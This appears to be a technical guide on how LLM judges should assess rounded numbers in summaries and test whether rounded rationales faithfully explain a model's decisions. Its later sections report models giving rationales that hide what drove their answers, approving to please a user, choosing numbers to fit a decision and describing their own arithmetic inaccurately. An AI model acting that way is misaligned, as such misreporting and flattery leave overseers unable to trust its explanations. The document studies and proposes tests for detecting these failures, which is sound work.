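| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 89%, 95% | 79%, 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95%, 97% | 61%, 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning | 89%, 92% | 68%, 58% |

If a judge prompt gives only examples of wrong numbers, the model may learn to reject any number that differs from the source. The prompt should therefore also include acceptable roundings, ideally with changes of similar size to the errors. For a source value of 489, "500" and "498" make a good pair because the acceptable number, 500, is further from the source than the unacceptable one.

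One of the claims shows why closeness is a poor guide. The claim was that some states were getting more than $330,000 per case of COVID-19, but the figure in the evidence was $300,000. Gemini treated the difference as minor without the warning examples and rejected the claim with them. The claim should be rejected whatever tolerance one prefers for rounding, because 330,000 is less round than 300,000 and the true figure is not "more than" $330,000. Ulmer and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for stated probabilities, where people can usually call 52 "50" but may mislead if they call 50 "52".

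### When the reported number is a word

Some summaries turn numbers into words, as when a 20% risk becomes "unlikely". This is like rounding to a very coarse scale whose points nobody has agreed on. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how well 19 models could convert probabilities to words and back. They gave a model a random whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase describing that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers.

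Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer phrases than there are numbers. If it uses *k* evenly spaced values, each covers a range of 100/*k* points, and the average distance from a number to the middle of its range is a quarter of that, or 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, which gives a minimum of 1.7 points, and its average error was 4.5 points, the lowest of the 19 models. Four small models had errors of 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 they would have had by always answering 50.

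Even 4.5 points is much more than the change from rounding to whole percentages, which is at most half a point. If a phrase covers several points around 40%, a reader can't tell from it whether the trial's response rate was 39.6% or 40.4%.

A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. Petridis and colleagues also compared the models with older studies of people, and found that models tended to assign higher chances to probability words than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. If a model summarises a 50% risk as "possible" and then checks its own summary, it may well accept the word, while many readers will think the risk is lower. A judge prompt should therefore give the range each probability word covers for the intended readers, or the judge should send such words to a person.

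Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent from one run to the next but didn't remove the upward shift. It also introduced new mistakes in a few cases. One small model, GPT-5.4 nano, assigned a 90% chance to the word "impossible" when asked to explain its answer.

### Writing the instructions

These results suggest a prompt that states the rule for rounding and asks for evidence in a fixed order. For the drug trial, it could read:

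> The reader is deciding whether to approve the drug, which requires a response rate of at least 40% before rounding. For each number in the summary, first copy the number exactly, with any words that qualify it, such as "about" or "more than". Next, copy the source number that measures the same thing, or, if the summary's number is the result of a calculation, write out the calculation. If you find neither, write "not found". Then decide whether the summary's number is an allowed rounding of the source number. Counts from 100 to 999 may be rounded to the nearest 10, 50 or 100 if this changes them by at most 5%, and percentages may be rounded to the nearest whole point. If the qualifying words set a limit, as "more than" does, compare the source number with that exact limit. Then check whether a threshold lies among the values that round to the summary's number. If one does, check whether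 the reader can tell from the summary which side of it the source number is on. Finally, choose a verdict of "supported", "not supported" or "can't tell".

A model that follows these instructions should reach the following verdicts:

| Summary | Source number | Allowed rounding | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "500 patients" | 489 | Yes | None | Supported |
| "498 patients" | 489 | No | None | Not supported |
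| "more than 500 patients" | 489 | No, because 489 is below the limit | None | Not supported |
| "a response rate of 40%" | 39.6% | Yes | 40%, and the summary doesn't give the side | Not supported |
| "almost 40%, so the drug fell short" | 39.6% | Yes | 40%, and the summary gives the side | Supported |

The judge's prompt has to state how much rounding to accept because small changes to that rule can change an evaluation's results. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a model to mark twelve other models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulations, under three versions of the instructions that differed only in whether they required exact numbers or accepted rounding within 0.1% or 1%. Seven of the twelve models moved by at least four places in the ranking. One was second when the judge required exact numbers and seventh when it accepted a difference of 1%.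 The top and bottom models were less than ten points apart under every version, so changes in a few verdicts could move a model several places. A team that publishes such a ranking should publish the rounding rule with it.

Naming the reader's question and the threshold in the prompt gives the model information it can't reliably get from the two texts. If the prompt writer doesn't know the threshold, they can use a separate query to ask the model for every comparison value in the task and the source. The team can check this list once and reuse it for every summary of the same source.

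Asking for the source number before the verdict wouldn't necessarily have changed Sonnet's answer about the 300 annotations, because the model had already found 278. But it would let a person quickly check whether the model matched the right numbers, and let a program apply the rounding rule. The program will treat 278 and 300 the same way every time, while the model might accept the rounding in one summary and reject it in the next. The model then only has to match the numbers and interpret the words around them.

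Fixed steps may also prevent mistakes that come from reasoning for too long. In Aarnes and Setty's test with false approximations, Qwen3-32B wrote more than three times as much reasoning when it was wrong as when it was right. On another altered claim, which gave 34,000 veterans where the evidence supported at most 23,000, its reasoning mentioned 23,000 almost 200 times. Harder claims probably cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't prove that shorter reasoning would have helped.

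The rule also needs to cover approximate sources. *WorldDB* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI models, includes a judge prompt that distinguishes an approximation in the reference answer from rounding that the model introduced. If the reference answer is "about 15 days", the judge accepts "14 days" as well as "15 days". This makes sense for a question whose answer is only roughly known, but a judge of summaries should reject "14 days" as falsely precise.

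### Testing the judge

None of these studies tested a prompt with all of these parts, so a team should first try it on cases that people have already labelled. The test set described earlier, with three versions of each number, would work for this. The team should also include true claims that use "about", since some models reject these too often, and run each case several times to find verdicts that change between runs.

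Results can depend on the judge model as well as the prompt. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared how well two models answered questions when their source covered only part of the answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku's own answers scored 0.10 higher than the other model's. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the difference disappeared, and Sonnet found many more unsupported claims in both models' answers. The study had only 30 cases and wasn't about rounding, but it shows that a ranking can depend on how lenient the judge is. If two judge models disagree about which system rounds more faithfully, the team should look at the cases behind the disagreement before trusting either ranking.

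A judge that does well on a balanced test set can still raise mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong numbers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. If 20 of every 1,000 numbers in real summaries are wrong, it will catch 18 of them and also reject 49 of the 980 correct numbers, so nearly three quarters of its rejections will be mistakes. People should therefore review the rejections before counting them as errors. They should also check a random sample of the numbers the judge accepted, because reviewing only the rejections can't reveal the errors the judge missed.

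## Testing whether a rationale that rounds still accounts for the answer

Comparing each number in a rationale with the source shows whether the numbers are right, but not whether they explain the model's answer. Suppose a model reads that a drug's response rate is 39.6% and writes, "The response rate is about 40%, the bar is 40%, so the drug is not approved." The rounding is fair and the decision is correct, but the model probably used the unrounded figure, which the rationale leaves out.

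Every rationale leaves something out, and researchers disagree about when an omission makes it unfaithful.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Much of the evidence that rationales are unfaithful comes from experiments in which a researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches its answer to C without mentioning the professor, the researcher counts its rationale as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and at least 80% of the rationales failed.

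Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test wrongly counts incomplete rationales as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on a vast number of simultaneous calculations, which a short sequence of sentences can only summarize. A rationale that omits the professor may still describe other things the model relied on. To check this, they replaced each rationale that had failed the test with three dots. If the answer then changed, the model must have been using the rationale. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one.

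Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 rationales for each question and estimated the probability that at least one rationale in a smaller batch would mention it. With the professor's hint and a batch of 16, that probability was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting, larger batches made little difference. They take the rise with larger batches as a sign of incompleteness, because a model that sometimes mentions the professor was probably influenced by the hint the rest of the time too.

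The batches are weaker evidence than the dots. If only one rationale in ten mentioned the hint, a batch of 16 would still have an 81% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>) of containing a mention. But a reader usually sees only one rationale. If one in ten rationales for the drug decision gives the rate as 39.6%, the other nine still don't explain the decision. The model that checked the rationales for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. However, the dots results held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

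Zaman and Srivastava consider a rationale detailed enough for practical purposes if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's answer, a property called simulatability. The drug rationale fails even this lenient standard, because an observer who reads only "The response rate is about 40%, the bar is 40%" has to guess the decision. If the bar were 30%, any observer would predict approval, and leaving out the decimal would be harmless. The check resembles the one for summaries, where we look for a threshold inside the rounding cell. For a rationale, though, the relevant threshold is the point at which the model's own answer changes, which may differ from the regulator's threshold.

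The observer shouldn't know the correct answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had judge models look for errors in worked solutions to physics problems, some of which reached a wrong answer. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the judges reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. An observer that knows the drug should be rejected may likewise accept almost any rationale that ends in rejection.

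Researchers who label rationales by hand also differ in how they treat omissions. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 rationales, and the signs of unfaithfulness they recorded most often were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%). These experts would probably object to the drug rationale, because it goes straight from two apparently equal numbers to a rejection. Yeadon and colleagues were looking for false steps, and their rules didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because its justification was missing. They would probably pass the same rationale, since both numbers are fair and the decision is right.

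Simulatability can be too lenient, because an observer may predict the model's answer for reasons the model didn't use. Suppose a drug has a response rate of 45%, and a model approves it because the user said the company hoped for approval. If the rationale is "The response rate is about 45%, which is above 40%", an observer will correctly predict approval, even though the response rate had no influence on the model. To exclude such cases, a definition of faithfulness must also consider what information the model used to reach its answer.

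### Measuring what the rationale leaves out

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a stricter definition. On their account, faithful reasoning carries information from the prompt *P* to the answer *A* through the rationale *C*. Someone who has read the rationale should therefore learn nothing more about the answer by also reading the prompt. Jia and colleagues call this completeness and write it as *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, where

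*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) = *H*(*A* | *C*) − *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*).

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *H*(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the rationale, and *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the prompt. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, no uncertainty remains, and the measure equals *H*(*A* | *C*).

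Suppose that the response rate is equally likely to be 39.6%, 39.8%, 40.0%, 40.2% or 40.4%, and that the model writes "about 40%" for all five. It decides from the exact rate, so with a threshold of 40% it rejects the first two and approves the other three. The amount that the rationale leaves unexplained is

−(2/5) log<sub>2</sub>(2/5) − (3/5) log<sub>2</sub>(3/5) ≈ 0.97 bits,

which is almost as much as a coin toss. With a threshold of 30%, the model approves all five and the rationale leaves nothing unexplained. The rounding is the same in both cases, so the completeness of a rationale depends on the decision as well as on how many digits the model drops.

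*C* should leave out any statement of the decision, such as the closing words "so the drug is not approved", because including it makes the measure zero for any rationale. *A* should be the decision alone. Suppose the threshold is 30% and *A* is the model's whole final answer, "Approved, with a response rate of 39.8%". There are then five possible answers, one for each rate, and "about 40%" leaves log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.32 bits unexplained, even though the decimal had no effect on the approval.

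The table applies the measure to models that decide and write in different ways, using the same five rates:

| How the model decides | What it writes | Threshold | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the exact rate | "About 40%" | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| From the exact rate | "About 40%" | 30% | 0 bits |
| From the exact rate | "Just under 40%" or "at least 40%" | 40% | 0 bits |
| Rounds the rate to 40% first | "About 40%" | 40% | 0 bits, though two of the five decisions are wrong |
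| Rejects every drug | "About 40%" | 40% | 0 bits |

The third row shows that a rationale can be complete without giving the decimal, as long as it gives the side of the threshold the number is on. The last row shows that a score of zero doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful. A model that rejects every drug gets zero whatever it writes, because its answers are never uncertain.

Jia and colleagues therefore add two requirements. The rationale must be sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to determine the answer, and necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. A model that rejects every drug fails the necessity test, because it would still reject the drug if someone changed "about 40%" to "about 60%" in its rationale.

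Jia and colleagues tried several ways of estimating these properties from a model's answer probabilities and internal workings. To estimate completeness, they stopped the model from reading the prompt while it produced its answer and measured how far the answer's probabilities shifted. This estimate became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer. To estimate necessity, they blocked the rationale instead, but this ranked two models in the wrong order. Measuring how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the rationale gave the right order, but it requires access to the model's weights.

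The "right" order came from how often each model's rationales mentioned following a hint, which was 89% for one model and 54% for the other. Zaman and Srivastava criticise this kind of test, and the comparison covered only two models. For a single rounded number, a judge can avoid these difficulties by running the model on each of the five rates and counting its decisions. The result depends on the rates the judge chooses. If nine cases in ten were below the threshold, the same "about 40%" would leave only 0.47 bits unexplained, so scores are comparable only between tests that use the same rates.

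### Changing the digits within the rounding cell

The information measure averages over several prompts. A judge can test whether the missing digits determined one particular answer by changing them and keeping the rationale the same.

Zaman and Srivastava used this kind of intervention with hints. They measured a hint's direct effect by adding it to the question, keeping a rationale the model had written without it, and checking how much more likely the hinted answer became. They measured the indirect effect, which passes through the rationale, by leaving the hint out of the question and inserting a rationale the model had written after seeing it.

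For the drug trial, the test of the direct effect would go as follows:

1. Ask the model for a decision on the report with 39.6%, and check that its rationale says only "about 40%". Cut the rationale off just before the decision.
2. Make copies of the report with rates of 39.8%, 40.0%, 40.2% and 40.4%. Change anything else that would give the rate away, such as the number of patients who responded.
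3. Attach the same rationale to the original and to each copy, and have the model finish it with a decision. Do this several times for each rate.
4. Repeat the test with a threshold of 30%. The decisions should now be the same for every rate.

If *c* is the fixed rationale, the direct effect of the missing digits is

P(approve | 40.4%, *c*) − P(approve | 39.6%, *c*).

A model that approves nine times in ten at 40.4% and once in ten at 39.6% has a direct effect of 0.8, so the digits dropped in rounding largely determine its decision.

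Staying within the rounding cell keeps the rationale consistent with the report, because "about 40%" fairly describes all five rates. If the judge changed the rate to 45%, the rationale would contradict the report, and that contradiction might explain the model's decision.

The pattern of decisions suggests how the model reached its answer:

| Decisions from 39.6% to 40.4% | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
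| Rejects below 40%, approves from 40% upward | The model used the decimal, so the rationale doesn't account for the decision |
| Approves at every rate | The model may have reasoned from the rounded number |
| Rejects at every rate | The model may think that the rate has to be more than 40%, or it may have rejected the drug for another reason |
| No clear pattern | The decision is close to a guess |

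A model that approves at every rate makes the wrong decision at 39.6% and 39.8%. If it writes "The response rate is about 40%, the bar is 40%, so the drug is approved", it may be explaining its mistake faithfully. A judge should mark the decision as wrong but shouldn't mark the explanation as unfaithful. A developer can use the explanation to see exactly where the model went wrong.

The model that rejects at every rate could also be giving a faithful explanation. If it requires a rate above 40%, then "about 40%, the bar is 40%, so the drug is not approved" is a complete account of its reasoning. The decision at 39.6% is right only by luck, because the same reasoning would reject a drug at 40.4%.

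When the decision stays the same at every rate, the judge still has to check whether the model used the number at all. One way is to leave 39.6% in the report and change the rationale to "about 35%". If approval turns into rejection, the number in the rationale affects the decision. If the decision doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because "about 35%" contradicts the report and the model may have used the report's figure instead.

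Digits can also influence a decision through the wording around the rounded number. Zaman and Srivastava took rationales that never mentioned the professor, inserted them into questions without the hint, and found that they still made the hinted answer more likely. Something similar could happen if a model writes "only about 40%" for 39.6% and "a solid 40%" for 40.4%. An observer could predict the decision from "only" or "solid", even though the decimal never appears. A judge should therefore also let the model write a new rationale for each copy of the report and look for differences in wording.

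That second version of the test is useful when a service doesn't let users edit the model's reasoning or insert their own. If the model writes the same "about 40%" for 39.6% and 40.4% but makes a different decision for each, the judge can reach much the same conclusion without inserting anything.

### Crossing the two kinds of faithfulness

With a source rate of 39.6%, a rationale can be faithful to the source, to the model's reasoning, to both or to neither:

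| | The rationale accounts for the answer | The rationale doesn't account for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The number is faithful to the source** | "39.6% is below 40%, so the drug is not approved" | "About 40%, the bar is 40%, so the drug is not approved", from a model that used the decimal |
| **The number is unfaithful to the source** | "40% meets the 40% bar, so the drug is approved", from a model that rounded first | "40% meets the 40% bar, so the drug is approved", from a model that approved to please the user |

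The two rationales in the bottom row are identical, so a judge has to change the prompt to tell the two models apart. If the report now gives a rate of 35%, the model that rounded first should reject the drug, while the model that was just agreeing with the user may still approve it.

Each failure needs a different fix. The model in the top right made the right decision and only has to explain it better, for example by writing "just under 40%". The model in the bottom left should compare the rate with the threshold before rounding. Correcting the number in the bottom right would improve the text, but the model would still decide for the wrong reason.

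Whether the final answer is correct is a separate question from whether the rationale is faithful. Of the rationales that Shen and colleagues collected, 790 led to a correct answer, and the experts judged 185 of these (23%) unfaithful. Another 393 led to a wrong answer, and the experts judged 189 of these (48%) faithful. The experts couldn't observe how the models reached their answers, so they based their judgments on signs in the text. Still, the labels suggest that a judge who passes every rationale with a correct answer will miss many unfaithful ones.

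Yeadon and colleagues found something similar in physics, where errors are easier to establish. They found a false step in the argument in 24 of 154 solutions with a correct final answer, but they didn't test whether the models had relied on those steps.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, reached a similar conclusion with a newer measure of faithfulness. They identified which earlier steps of a rationale logically support each later step, then measured how much the model also depended on earlier steps that don't. For example, a rationale might set aside an early estimate of 38% that still influences the model's decision. In maths and multi-step questions, this dependence was more common when the model was uncertain of its answer, but it wasn't consistently linked to whether the answer was right. The measure treats the prompt as known throughout, so it wouldn't detect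 the model's use of a decimal taken straight from the trial report.

### Results that the written numbers can't produce

A judge can sometimes recover the unrounded number with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is calculating how many patients a clinic treats in a year and writes "about 40 times 12", followed by 468. The product of 40 and 12 is 480, but 39 × 12 is 468. If the source lists 39 patients a month, the model almost certainly multiplied the exact number and rounded only in the text.

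If a rationale about a trial goes from "500 patients" and "a 40% response rate" to "194 responders", the model probably multiplied the trial's unrounded numbers, because the rounded ones give 200.

Even a rounded result can rule out the number written beside it as the one used in the calculation. If the model gives the clinic's yearly total as "about 470", rounded to the nearest ten, the unrounded total is between 465 and 475. Dividing by 12 gives a monthly number between 38.75 and about 39.6, which excludes 40. A total of "about 500", rounded to the nearest hundred, would fit both 39 and 40, because it could come from anything between 37.5 and about 45.8 patients a month.

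The total of 468 is correct, so the mismatch is no reason to reject it. But the written calculation didn't produce that total, so a reader who checks the working will find an error that the model didn't make. If the model had written 480, the working would faithfully explain the answer, but the total would be 12 patients too high. Neither version does much harm to a reader who wants only a rough total.

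A judge should also consider that the model may have copied 468 from elsewhere in the source or multiplied 40 by 12 incorrectly. Changing 39 to 41 in the source would help the judge decide, because 41 also rounds to 40. If the model then writes "about 40 times 12" and gets 492, which is 41 times 12, it is using the exact number.

### What studies have found about numbers in reasoning traces

Researchers have found several kinds of misleading numbers in reasoning traces. Most of these findings concern copying, calculation or invented facts, but two directly concern rounding.

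Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many items there were. The typical model counted reliably up to about 50 items, and the best up to 627. Beyond a model's limit, many of its wrong answers were round numbers that had little to do with the true count. So when a source lists patients without giving a total, "about 500 patients" could be a guess by a model that lost count, even if the true number is 489. A judge can shorten the list to 430 patients and see whether the model still writes 500. Real patient records differ from one another, which probably makes them easier to count than identical symbols.

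In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that rounding can make a test of reasoning useless. They asked models to update a probability given new information, and rounded both the model's answer and the correct one to two decimal places. In many problems, the new information changed the probability too little to show after rounding. If it moved the probability from 0.412 to 0.414, for example, a model that ignored it would still be marked correct. Lu and colleagues left such problems out of their main analysis. For the same reason, a trial with a response rate of 45% can't show whether a model uses decimals when it compares the rate with 40%, so a test needs cases close to the threshold.

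Lu and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning. Wrong answers often came from mistakes about probability, but some came from copying the wrong value out of the problem or from adding or multiplying incorrectly. A rationale with a miscopied number is unfaithful to the source, but it still explains the wrong answer if the model went on to use that number. Copying also gets harder with length. The two models that Dai and Fan tested could copy a string of identical items exactly up to a few hundred items, but began to make errors on longer strings.

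A model can also write a wrong number and then silently continue from the right one. For example, it might copy 489 patients as 498 and then calculate with 489. The result doesn't follow from the line above, just as 468 doesn't follow from "about 40 times 12". But "about 40" is a fair description of 39, while 498 is a copying error that the model should have acknowledged. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) calls these silent corrections "restoration errors".

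In their main experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and whether it came out earlier. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both. When they did, they often gave different release dates for the same film, so that each answer seemed to follow from the dates. Less often, they gave the same reasoning both times but didn't reverse the answer, so one of the answers couldn't follow from the reasoning. The share of pairs with systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini. These models are now old, and current ones may have different rates.

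The same method could show whether a model rounds to suit its answer, though none of these examples involved rounding. A judge could ask whether the trial's response rate reached 40% and, in a separate conversation, whether it fell short of 40%. If the model answers yes to both, writing "40%" the first time and "39.6%" the second, it is fitting the precision to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording their film questions may change which release date a model recalls. Such a change in recall is a much less likely explanation for contradictory answers when the exact figure is in the prompt.

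In other cases, the number that decides the answer never appears in the reasoning. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model often repeated the professor's wrong guesses, but its rationales rarely mentioned them. The model copied a number from the prompt rather than rounding one, but the test is the same as for a missing decimal. The judge changes the number in the prompt, keeps the rationale fixed and checks whether the answer changes.

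Asking the model how it reached a number is a poor substitute for such tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers examined the model's internal workings and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties, and the other worked out from the last digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Together, these results give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

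An observer who follows the school method will also get 95, so the explanation passes the simulatability test even though the model used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The rough estimate inside the model isn't the kind of rounding a judge checks, because the model took in exact numbers and gave an exact result. Still, if a model's description of its own addition can be wrong, a judge shouldn't rely on its claim about whether it rounded 39.6% before deciding.

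Haiku gave that description after it had answered, whereas reasoning written before an answer can help produce it. But when the researchers gave Haiku a hard calculation and a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate number that would lead to that result. A model already likely to approve the drug could arrive at "about 40%" in the same way. Changing the rate within the rounding cell wouldn't expose this, because the model would approve at every rate, as would one that had actually rounded the number. The judge can instead lower the reported rate to 38% and let the model write a new rationale. A model that rounds to whole percentages should now write 38% and reject the drug. If it writes "about 40%" again and approves, it is probably choosing the number to fit the decision.
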